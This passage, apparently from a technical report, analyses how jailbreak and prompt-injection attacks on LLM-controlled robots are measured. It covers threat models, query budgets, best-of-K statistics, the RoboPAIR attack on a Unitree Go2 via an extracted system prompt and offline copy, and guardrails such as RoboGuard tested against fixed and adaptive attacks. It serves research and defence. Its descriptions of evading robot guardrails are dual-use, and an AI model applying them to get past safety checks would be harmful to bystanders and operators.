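An attack success rate also depends on what the attacker knew about the robot and how many times it could try. Security researchers describe these conditions in a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Two studies can report very different rates because their threat models differ, even if they use the same robot, harmful goals and definition of success.

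### White-box, gray-box, black-box and no-box

Researchers often sum up an attacker's access in a single label. Robey and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if they have full access to the system, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A gray-box attacker has partial access, and a black-box attacker can only send instructions and observe what comes back. Zhang and colleagues add a stricter category, "no-box", for someone who talks to the robot like any other user, knows nothing about its language model and can't make the many queries that an automated search needs.

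These labels describe how open each system was, which can differ from what the attackers used.

| System | Label | What the attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | white-box | The model's answers (RoboPAIR doesn't need the weights) |
| Jackal | gray-box | The planner's system prompt and function list, and typed instructions |
| Go2 | black-box | The extracted system prompt, an offline copy of the assistant, and spoken instructions |
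| UR3e and myCobot arms | no-box | Prompts written to suit the arm's system prompt, and spoken instructions |

The Go2's label, "black-box", is the most misleading. By the time the researchers read a RoboPAIR prompt to the robot, they had its system prompt and had already found a prompt that worked on their copy. They had also asked the robot repeatedly which version of GPT it used, and it consistently answered GPT-3.5. The label is defensible in that they obtained all this by talking to the robot, but the result doesn't show how well RoboPAIR would work on a robot whose system prompt stayed secret.

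Zhang and colleagues built the arm's software themselves and worded their contextual jailbreak to fit its system prompt. An outsider would have had to guess what that prompt said. A fairly generic jailbreak might have worked just as well, but the study can't show this because nobody attacked the arm without inside knowledge.

A few sentences describing what the attacker knows and can do are more useful than a label. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. Each participant controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They could see which tools the agent had used but not the full definitions of those tools, and the agent had a single turn to respond. The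 researchers consider these conditions more generous to attackers than most real ones, and readers can judge that from the description.

### Ten direct requests instead of one

The query budget is the number of tries an attacker gets at the target before researchers count the result. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

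1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with more tries, even when p is small. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of tries. It succeeds at least once about 60% of the time with 90 tries and about 98% of the time with 400.

Direct requests to the Go2 succeeded in 3 of 35 trials, or 8.6%, but all three successes came from two of the seven harmful actions. If every action were equally easy, the probability of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − (32/35)¹⁰, or about 59%.

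| Action | Success on one try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Covert surveillance | 40% (2 of 5) | 99% |
| Bomb delivery | 20% (1 of 5) | 89% |
| Each of the other five | 0% (0 of 5) | 0% |
| Average | 8.6% | 27% |

The average is 27% because extra tries don't help with an action that has already succeeded or one that never will. On these figures, even unlimited tries would raise it only to 29%, or two actions out of seven. Nguyen and colleagues warn that applying the formula to an average over unequal requests generally gives the wrong answer.

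But the 27% is probably too low, because five failures don't prove that an action is impossible. If direct requests for each of the other five actions worked 5% of the time, there would still be a 28% chance that all 25 of those trials failed. At that rate, at least one of ten tries would succeed 56% of the time, averaged over all the actions. Five trials per action are too few to show which figure is closer.

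### Search and repetition

RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on the Go2, with up to ten rounds of search on the copy. Repeating a direct request ten times would probably have succeeded much less often, so rewording the request probably helped more than repetition would have. PAIR is a fairer comparison than direct requests because it also had ten rounds on the same copy. It succeeded in only 17 trials, so the number of tries can't explain RoboPAIR's advantage over PAIR.

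The hand-written template is a stronger baseline. With one try per trial, it succeeded in 31 of 35 trials, including at least three out of five for every action. According to the formula, ten tries per trial would have raised its success rate above 99.9% on every action. The template might therefore have matched RoboPAIR on the Go2 if both had been given the same number of tries.

Repeating the template on the Jackal would probably have added little, because it failed only at spying, where it never worked. RoboPAIR did find prompts that worked for spying. Repetition doesn't improve a prompt's chance of success on each try, so searching for a better prompt is most valuable for goals where the available prompts almost never work.

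The formula also assumes that each try is a fresh attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires some variation, either in the prompt or in how the target or its defence responds. It recommends counting the different responses to each request and dividing by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that the tries were fresh. Zhang and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer, to zero, so giving one of those models the same text again would mostly have produced the same answer.

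RoboPAIR breaks the assumption in another way, because each round builds on the results of earlier ones. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, excludes PAIR and similar searches from a mathematical model of repeated tries. The formula can't predict how RoboPAIR's success grows from round to round, so a study would have to measure it.

### Comparing one try with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues note that published "attack success rates" usually measure the share of harmful requests that succeed rather than the share of individual attacks that work. A request counts as one success if any try at it works, so researchers can raise the rate by allowing more tries.

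Their main example is *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, a chatbot study from 2023. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, and 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The 89% counts the best of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% counts a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures can't show which attack is better.

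Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate on a single try stayed around 20% under nearly all settings. When they counted the best of 49 answers, it rose with the temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never worked. Over 49 tries, those requests became likely to succeed at least once.

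They also tested plain repetition by putting 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature and without any jailbreak. This succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best method on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges were different, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but plain repetition evidently beats some elaborate attacks.

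Repeated tries can work even at an ordinary temperature. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B at such a setting. According to their strictest automated judge, none succeeded with one try each, but half did with 100 tries each. An informal check by hand put that last figure at 42%.

A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave a 100% success rate, partly because more tries give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, it will report a success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 tries at each, even if no attack worked. Researchers therefore need to check a judge's accuracy on whole sets of tries as well as on single answers.

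Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of fiction, 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five answers per request, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

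### How success grows with more tries

The uneven results on the Go2 are a small case of something researchers have since found in much larger experiments. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. Each request followed the formula, but the average over all requests grew much more slowly because a few of them hardly ever worked. For most models, the share of requests still unbroken after many tries followed a power law:

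unbroken share ≈ a × K⁻ᵇ

The values of a and b depend on the model and the attack. If b is 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many tries to cut the unbroken share to a tenth of its earlier value. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request worked on it within the budget, so no very hard requests slowed the average down.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries from data on 100 tries per request. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate, as in the 27% calculation for the Go2, gave estimates that were off by 12 points and almost always too low, because that method assigns zero chance of success to any request that hasn't worked yet.

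They also found that the attack that works better on one try may not work better on 15. A model trained to write jailbreaks did better on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini than an attack that scrambles letters and changes capitals at random, but by the fifteenth try the random attack was doing better.

Biroli disputes the clean power law. In tests on small open models with up to 10,000 tries per request, the exponent b rose with the number of tries. If this holds more widely, predictions with a fixed exponent will underestimate attackers who can make very many tries.

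Results for more capable models come mainly from tests of prompt injection on software agents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five harmful tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat covers Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6 without added safeguards. The last column of the table shows what the simple formula predicts from the average on one try.

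| Model and setting | One try | Many tries | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 0% | 0% after 200 | 0% |

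The formula overestimates the attacker's success whenever some tasks are much harder than others, most of all at large budgets. A test with one try misleads in the opposite direction, because a 4.7% success rate suggests far less risk than the 63% reached with more tries. The two rows for Opus 4.6 also show that the rate depends heavily on the setting, so none of these rates can be applied directly to a robot.

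Attacks succeed less often on newer models. In a Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 tries, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

Some studies report success per attempt instead of per goal, which gives much lower rates. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants broke every model at least once. The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

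### Limits on a physical robot, and ways around them

An attacker can send a chatbot thousands of prompts at once. Robey and colleagues note that robots usually have limited computing power and can't process queries in parallel, which makes it more useful for an attack to work within a few tries. Feng and colleagues found that the letter-scrambling attack needed 484 tries per request to succeed on 95% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. At one minute per spoken instruction, 484 tries would take about eight hours for each harmful goal.

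Those eight hours would also be conspicuous. People nearby may hear someone repeatedly telling a robot to block a fire exit, and a half-successful try may knock something over. The manufacturer can log refused instructions and investigate when they pile up, and it can have the robot lock a user out. If the Go2 had stopped accepting instructions after three tries, the estimate for direct requests would have been 18% instead of 27%. However, a lockout would also affect cooperative users when the robot wrongly refused them.

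Practical limits apply to software too. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed a test copy of the AI assistant OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. By then the model had cost $500 to run, and the number of emails had led Google to suspend an account.

An offline copy removes most of these limits. The Go2 didn't have to move while RoboPAIR searched, and nobody near it would have heard a failed prompt. Unitree's logs would have contained only the finished attacks and the questions that extracted the system prompt. OpenAI could still have noticed the search, because the copy ran on its servers, but an attacker could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computer. A lockout after three refusals wouldn't have stopped the finished prompts, because all of them worked when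 the researchers read them aloud.

An attacker without a copy of the target can practise on a different model and hope that the attack transfers. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Attacks may also transfer between settings. In CAISI's earlier tests, attacks developed on simulated office tasks also worked on an agent that handled travel, Slack messages or banking.

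A robot that runs on a small, cheap model could therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed against a leading chatbot. But these results come from software agents, and jailbreaks made for chatbots often fail on robots.

If someone finds a prompt that works on one robot and posts it online, owners of the same robot model with the same software can use it without searching for their own. Someone who would never have made 500 tries then needs only one, at least until the manufacturer changes the language model or the system prompt.

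### What a study has to report

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another team would need to check and repeat a jailbreak test. For a robot, the list should also separate tries on a copy from tries on the robot itself. The table gives a minimum version of this list, filled in for RoboPAIR on the Go2.

| What to report | RoboPAIR on the Go2 |
|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge and access | Extracted system prompt and function list, an offline copy, voice access to the robot |
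| The target's model and settings | GPT-3.5 according to the robot, not confirmed by Unitree |
| Tries on a copy | Up to ten rounds of search |
| Tries on the robot | One spoken prompt per trial |
| When the search stops | Top ratings for both harm and working code, or the end of round ten |
| What counts as success, and who decides | The robot physically performs the action, checked by two experts |
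| What the percentage counts | Trials, with five for each of seven actions |
| Results for each goal | 5 of 5 on every action |
| Direct requests with the same budget | Missing, because each direct request had only one try |

Without the last row, researchers can't separate the effect of an attack from the effect of extra tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unaltered requests twice, once with a single try and once with as many tries as the attack gets.

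They also recommend reporting success rates for several different numbers of tries where possible. A manufacturer could then look up the rate for three tries if its robot locks people out after three refusals, or the rate for several hundred if anyone can buy the same robot and practise on it at home.

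## Testing a defence with fixed attacks and with attacks adapted to it

Suppose a manufacturer tests a new guardrail for its robot on 200 jailbreak prompts that used to work, and the guardrail blocks them all. If it does this by rejecting every instruction that mentions a film or a game, an attacker may guess the reason after three rejections in a row and leave the film out of the next prompt. The 200 prompts are a fixed attack set, meaning they were prepared without access to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence being tested.

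Prompts get onto such a list because they beat a language model. Nobody selected them for beating the guardrail, which may not have existed at the time. On a guarded robot, an attack has to get through twice:

P(harmful plan reaches the robot) = P(planner complies) × P(guardrail lets the plan through, given that the planner complied)

Someone who develops an attack on an unguarded robot maximises only the chance that the prompt works on the planner. If the robot has a guardrail, the attacker will try to maximise the chance that the prompt both works on the planner and gets past the guardrail, and may prefer a prompt that works on the planner less often if the guardrail seldom detects it.

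The gap can be very large for chatbots and software agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Robot defences have had far fewer adaptive tests, and the most detailed was of RoboGuard.

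### How RoboGuard works

Ravichandran and colleagues designed RoboGuard to check a planner's proposals before the robot acts on them. The developer gives it a description of the robot's functions and a few safety rules in ordinary language. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to physically harm anyone and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.

While the robot runs, a separate language model receives these rules and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the connections between them. The model works out step by step what each rule requires in this scene and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. If the map shows a person next to region 5, for example, the model might write a formula that forbids the robot from ever going to region 5. Ravichandran and colleagues call this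 model the "root of trust". It never receives the user's instruction, so an attacker can't use that instruction to manipulate it.

A conventional program then turns the formulas into an automaton, a kind of flow chart of permitted and forbidden sequences of actions, and checks the planner's proposed actions against it. A plan that passes goes ahead unchanged. If a plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas and is meant to keep as much of the original as they allow.

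Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are right. If the model doesn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon, the program will enforce constraints that omit that danger. RoboGuard's failures in the tests came from gaps like this. They became more common when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, which raised RoboPAIR's success rate on the office maps from 4.3% to 12.8%. The rate rose to 25.7% when they also made the model's answers more random.

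The formulas depend on the map, so they change as the robot explores. In one trial, a real Jackal was told to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot look around. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from that person.

### From 92.3% to 2.3%, and back up to 5.2%

Ravichandran and colleagues added RoboGuard to their GPT-4o planner and repeated the simulated tests of 70 harmful requests, with 210 runs per attack.

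| Attack | What the attacker could use | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Hand-written template | Nothing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, fixed | The unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adaptive | RoboGuard's verdicts | not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, adaptive | Verdicts and the map | not applicable | 2.9% |
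| RoboPAIR, adaptive | Verdicts, rules, formulas and reasoning | not applicable | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, adaptive | All of these | not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all its safe tasks with RoboGuard switched on. On the real Jackal, RoboGuard stopped all 35 fixed RoboPAIR prompts, but the researchers didn't test the adaptive versions there.

Against fixed attacks, this is a very large improvement. The adaptive results are also good, though not as good as the paper's conclusion suggests. It puts unsafe behaviour at "under 3%" even in adversarial settings, but two of the four adaptive versions exceeded that. Attacks succeeded more often with each increase in access, but 2.3% and 5.2% of 210 runs are only about 5 and 11 successes, a difference that could be due to chance.

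### How hard the adaptive attacker tried

Giving an existing attack more information doesn't necessarily make it a strong test of a new defence. All four adaptive versions were RoboPAIR with extra material in the attacker model's prompt. RoboPAIR searches by rewording instructions, but RoboGuard's rule-writing model doesn't receive those instructions, so rewording could help only by steering the planner towards a harmful action that the formulas had missed.

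An attacker who started from RoboGuard's design would probably consider attacking the map, since every formula depends on it. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a severely compromised map would lead to safety failures, but none of their attacks altered the map.

The search was also short. The paper counts 15 language-model calls per attack, but RoboPAIR ran for only five rounds, so each round probably included one call each to the attacker, the planner and the judge. That would give each attack five tries at the robot, compared with the ten allowed in the original RoboPAIR experiments.

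*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* warns that a guardrail that uses a language model may have the same weakness as the planner if the two share a model family or a corrupted view of the world. GPT-4o filled both roles in the RoboGuard tests. Shielding the guardrail from the user's words removes one way to attack both copies at once, but a gap in GPT-4o's knowledge of what is dangerous would still affect both.

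In the adaptive tests, RoboPAIR couldn't quickly develop a reliable attack even when it could see RoboGuard's reasoning. These results can't establish how well RoboGuard would withstand an attack designed to beat it.

### Adaptive tests by other teams

In October 2026, an outside team (Taheri, Taban and colleagues) repeated the test in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. They ran RoboPAIR on the same 70 requests against four defences. In the adaptive version, the attacker received detailed feedback on each defence's internal decisions after every attempt.

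| Defence | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| One model that judges and revises the plan | 3 of 70 (4.3%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| RoboGuard | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 7 of 70 (10.0%) |
| SafePlan | 2 of 70 (2.9%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) |
| RuleGraph | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

SafePlan screens the instruction, writes conditions that the plan must meet and checks the plan against them. Against fixed prompts it did better than both RoboGuard and the single judge, but under adaptive attack it did worse than the single judge. Each rate is based on only a handful of successes, so the ranking of the defences may be due to chance. However, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the fixed prompts against every defence that it beat at least once.

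RuleGraph is Taheri and colleagues' own design. It splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones, makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and then merges the plans, with checks along the way. The attack succeeded in none of 70 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. It was again a RoboPAIR-style search, so RuleGraph has not yet been tested against an attack designed around its weak points.

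Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in these tests did so because of a wrong formula. In a separate set of household instructions, one request included leaving an oven on with its door open, and RoboGuard's model wrote a formula that forbade the robot to switch the oven *off*. In another case, the attacker wanted a carbon monoxide detector moved away from its outlet. The formulas forbade switching it off but not moving it, and one required it to end up on the closet shelf, as the attacker intended. A model shielded from the instruction seems unlikely to have written a formula that matched the attacker's goal, so this version of RoboGuard may have differed from the original.

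A guardrail can also make its decision without a language model. The one in *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) compares every action with a digitally signed description of the approved task. If the signed task is a delivery to Room 101, the guardrail rejects a plan to go to Room 103, even if a sign in the corridor persuaded the planner to go there. Chepuri and Srivastava tried fixed templates and an automated search on two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5 7B. The planners followed the attacker in 109 of 240 trials, and the guardrail rejected all 109 resulting actions.

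That result follows almost directly from the design, since the attacks targeted the planner, which doesn't influence the guardrail's decision. A harder test would attack whatever the guardrail relies on, such as the robot's ability to tell the two rooms apart. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that a signature doesn't show that a task is safe or correctly written, since a malicious owner could sign a harmful one.

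Nobody appears to have published a test in which skilled people spent days trying to defeat a robot guardrail.

### Six guardrails in the same simulated household

Most teams test their guardrail on their own robot and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues instead tested six guardrails, one at a time, on the same simulated household robot with 300 unsafe instructions and five attacks. The attacks were RoboPAIR, POEX and the three from *BadRobot*.

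Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are models trained to classify inputs as safe or unsafe. In MADRA, several language-model agents debate the instruction. AgentSpec applies explicit rules to each action, and RoboSafe checks each action against conditions that a language model writes for the situation.

The harm rates in the table are for GPT-4o as the planner. The last column is for DeepSeek-V3.2. The versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard shown here read only the text of the instruction.

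| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm, average of five attacks | Harm, most effective attack | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 47.7% | 55.3% | none |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 35.6% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 23.9% | 29.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction | 20.1% | 32.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | 19.7% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
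| MADRA | The instruction | 13.4% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 5.8% | 12.0% | 74.9% |

All of these guardrails helped, but none of the attacks appears to have been adapted to them. *BadRobot*'s attacks use prepared wording or a single rewrite, and POEX found its computer-generated endings on a separate open model. RoboPAIR refined its prompts for ten rounds "against the target planner", according to Wang and colleagues. An automated attack adapts only to what is present during its search, which here was the planner, so RoboPAIR's prompts were also a fixed attack on the guardrails.

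The column for the most effective attack gives a rough idea of what even an attacker who adapts very little could gain. An attacker who only learned which of the five existing attacks worked best on Llama Guard would cause harm in 33% of episodes instead of 20%. The most effective attack also varies between guardrails. RoboPAIR was the least effective attack on Llama Guard, at 9.7%, and the most effective on EMBGuard, at 35.4%. A tester would therefore conclude that Llama Guard is far safer than EMBGuard if they used only RoboPAIR, and the reverse if they used only POEX.

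### Why RoboGuard's results differ so much

In its developers' simulations, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. In Wang and colleagues' simulated household, it cut the rate of harm under RoboPAIR only from 49.7% to 29.4%. Attacks adapted to RoboGuard can't explain the difference, because both tests used prompts developed on the unguarded planner. The definition of success can't explain it either, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harm occurred in the simulator, which should have made RoboGuard look better.

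The tasks are a more likely reason. The RoboGuard tests used a wheeled robot and seven harmful actions, most of which involve going somewhere or approaching someone. A formula that puts a place off limits works well against these actions, and the three safety rules cover them closely. The household instructions involve a wider range of hazards, and the danger often comes from combining two ordinary objects. Rules about privacy, injury and hazardous areas don't clearly forbid a robot from breaking a mug or pouring water on a laptop.

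Setting up someone else's guardrail is also difficult. Yeke and colleagues tested RoboGuard with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview and saved attack prompts, and had to create the map, function list and rules that RoboGuard needs. They found that it sometimes dropped words that showed the danger, such as "boiling" or "violently", when it translated an instruction into function calls. RoboGuard lowered the model's acceptance of RoboPAIR prompts from 56% to 36% on average, and from 81% to 31% on the researchers' own images. Acceptance of conceptual deception stayed at 75%, with no change on any of the six image collections.

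Acceptance of benign instructions was between 89% and 98% without RoboGuard and rose to 100% on every collection with it. A check that only blocks instructions can't raise acceptance, so adding RoboGuard probably also changed how the test produced its verdicts.

Wang and colleagues report that 82% of attacks bypassed RoboGuard, and define a bypass as an episode in which the guardrail never intervenes. RoboGuard therefore intervened in the other 18%. Even if all of those episodes would otherwise have ended in harm, the harm rate could have fallen only from 47.7% to about 30%, yet it fell to 23.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduction to RoboGuard's ability to make the planner try again. If so, some episodes in which RoboGuard sent a plan back and accepted the revision may have been counted as bypasses, in which case the 82% would overstate how often it failed to intervene.

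The 2.3% is therefore best read as a result for one robot, a short list of harmful actions, and rules that suited them. A company that wants to use RoboGuard on a kitchen robot needs to test it in kitchens.

### Blocking attacks and blocking chores

RoboSafe had by far the lowest harm rate in the comparison, but it also made the robot almost useless. With GPT-4o as the planner, it blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

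RoboSafe's low harm rate owes little to distinguishing attacks from safe instructions, since it intervened in 93% of attacks and 91% of safe instructions. A guardrail that blocked 91% of all instructions at random would reduce harm under attack from 47.7% to 4.3% (0.09 × 47.7%), which is lower than RoboSafe's 5.8%. The robot would then complete about 6% of its safe tasks, slightly fewer than with RoboSafe. Llama Guard, which reads only the instruction, intervened in 60% of attacks and under 3% of safe instructions.

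*RoboSafe* (2025), the paper that introduced the guardrail, also used GPT-4o and tasks from SafeAgentBench, but it reports that guarded robots completed a far higher share of safe tasks, 89% on average. Under *BadRobot*'s contextual jailbreak, the robots carried out 5.2% of harmful instructions, close to the 4.7% that Wang and colleagues found. If Wang and colleagues had tested only attacks, their results would have appeared to confirm the original paper.

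Several differences might explain the collapse. The robots in the original paper were better at housework even without a guardrail, completing at least 95% of safe tasks. The original RoboSafe used a camera image to list the objects in view, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as a text-only guardrail. Its starting examples of safe and dangerous behaviour also came from the training part of SafeAgentBench, which may have suited it to the original test.

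RoboSafe is an extreme case of a common trade-off between blocking attacks and allowing safe instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama Guard and EMBGuard a camera image as well as text, both blocked fewer safe instructions but let more attacks through. When EMBGuard checked plans, the share of safe instructions it blocked fell from 31% to 19%, while the share of attacks that bypassed it rose from 38% to 66%. The researchers suggest that an image full of harmless household objects may dilute the signs of an attack.

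Defences can also cause delays. On safe tasks, RoboSafe's own processing took about 23 seconds per episode, RoboGuard's about 8 seconds, and AgentSpec's almost no time. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* recommends reporting such delays and false stops alongside the fall in attack success.

Counting instructions only as blocked or allowed can also hide the loss of harmless chores when a defence blocks a mixed instruction. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which combine ordinary chores with one harmful step. The right response is to do the chores and skip the harmful step, or to refuse if no part of the instruction is harmless. RoboGuard responded correctly in 16% of cases, SafePlan in 20% and RuleGraph in 84%. RoboGuard and SafePlan usually failed because they treated the instruction as a whole. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in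 a separate set that was entirely safe.

### Uses and limits of a fixed set

A fixed attack set works well as a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. If a robot fails on two of 500 stored prompts before an update and on 40 afterwards, the update has almost certainly weakened its defence. Because the prompts stay the same, a manufacturer can also use them to compare two settings of a guardrail, and another laboratory can repeat the test. The set should also include safe instructions, or a setting that blocks everything will look like an improvement.

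A guardrail that stops all 500 prompts on a fixed list probably also stops close variations of them. But a perfect score doesn't show how well the guardrail would do against someone who studies it, or whether it would hold up longer than a guardrail with a slightly worse score. The list also becomes less useful as developers tune their guardrails to it, which they may do unintentionally if they draw examples from the same benchmark. Keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly slows this down.

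When an adaptive test finds no successful attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to find one. A study of a guardrail should state what the attacker knew, how many tries they had, and which parts of the system they could influence, such as the robot's map.

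## Who can give instructions to a deployed robot

Tests of guardrails usually assume the attacker can already talk to the robot. In a hospital or a home, dozens of people may be able to talk to it, and others can reach it without speaking, through an app, a radio link or a notice on the wall. How much a jailbreak would help each of them depends on what they could already make the robot do.

### The parties and their channels

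The table lists the parties whose words or signals can reach a robot's language model or motors. The operator, such as a hospital pharmacy, assigns the robot its jobs, while a remote operator steers it. The entries describe typical arrangements, which vary between products.

| Party | Channel | Can the robot tell who it is? | What they can do without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Updates, system prompt, cloud services | Usually, if updates carry a digital signature | Change the behaviour of every robot it has sold |
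| Operator | Job assignments and settings | Usually, through a login | Send the robot anywhere it can go |
| Owner | App, controller, voice, sometimes programming tools | Through an account or controller, rarely by voice | Steer it by hand, install software, switch off some safeguards |
| Household member or co-worker | Voice, sometimes a shared app | Rarely | Give it ordinary tasks |
| Bystander | Voice and gestures | Rarely | Give it ordinary tasks if it listens to everyone, or block its path |
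| Remote operator | Video link and direct steering | Usually, through a login | Move the robot and look through its cameras |
| Network intruder | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or cloud flaws | No, because the intruder can pass as an authorised user | Anything from watching the cameras to full control |
| Other robots | Messages, shared maps, radio | It may recognise the robot but not know that someone has taken it over | Pass on tasks and false information |
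| Author of text the robot can read | Signs, labels, QR codes, screens | No | Mislead it about facts, such as whether a door is locked |

Voice is a poor way to identify who is giving a robot instructions. Unless the developer adds speaker information, the text that reaches the model doesn't indicate who spoke, so the model may receive exactly the same input from the owner, a guest or a television.

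A manufacturer can still send instructions to a robot after selling it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, treats wireless updates and cloud services as a separate layer of the robot. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found that Unitree's G1 humanoid also sent data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. A manufacturer doesn't need a jailbreak because it writes the rules that a jailbreak gets around, but anyone who breaks into its cloud may gain some of its control over the robots.

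Text can also reach a robot from outside the building. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes calendar invitations with hidden instructions that made Google's assistant open windows and turn off lights. A household robot that reads its owner's calendar or email could receive instructions the same way.

### The test of added capability

The voice jailbreak that Robey and colleagues used on the Go2 would work equally well for the robot's owner and for a passer-by. It is much more useful to the passer-by, though, because the owner can already use the controller to steer the robot dog into someone and the passer-by can't.

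This comparison can serve as a general test. Let W be the set of harms that a person could cause with the access, skill and strength they already have. Let J be the set of harms they could cause if they also had a working jailbreak. For that person, the jailbreak adds only the harms in J that aren't in W. W has to include harms people can cause by hand, because someone standing next to the fish tank can pour in the bleach without a robot.

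An owner who has every password may still lack the skill to program the robot, and a jailbreak in ordinary words could save them months of learning. A jailbreak can also make a harm that was already possible easier to commit or harder to trace, so an attack that adds nothing to J may still be worth preventing.

The owner of a Go2 at home gains little from jailbreaking it, but a neighbour gains some control over where the robot walks and what it photographs. The standard robot has no arm, which limits the damage. A stranger would gain more from directing a police robot, because it would give them a camera in places that the police normally keep people out of. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2 by September 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

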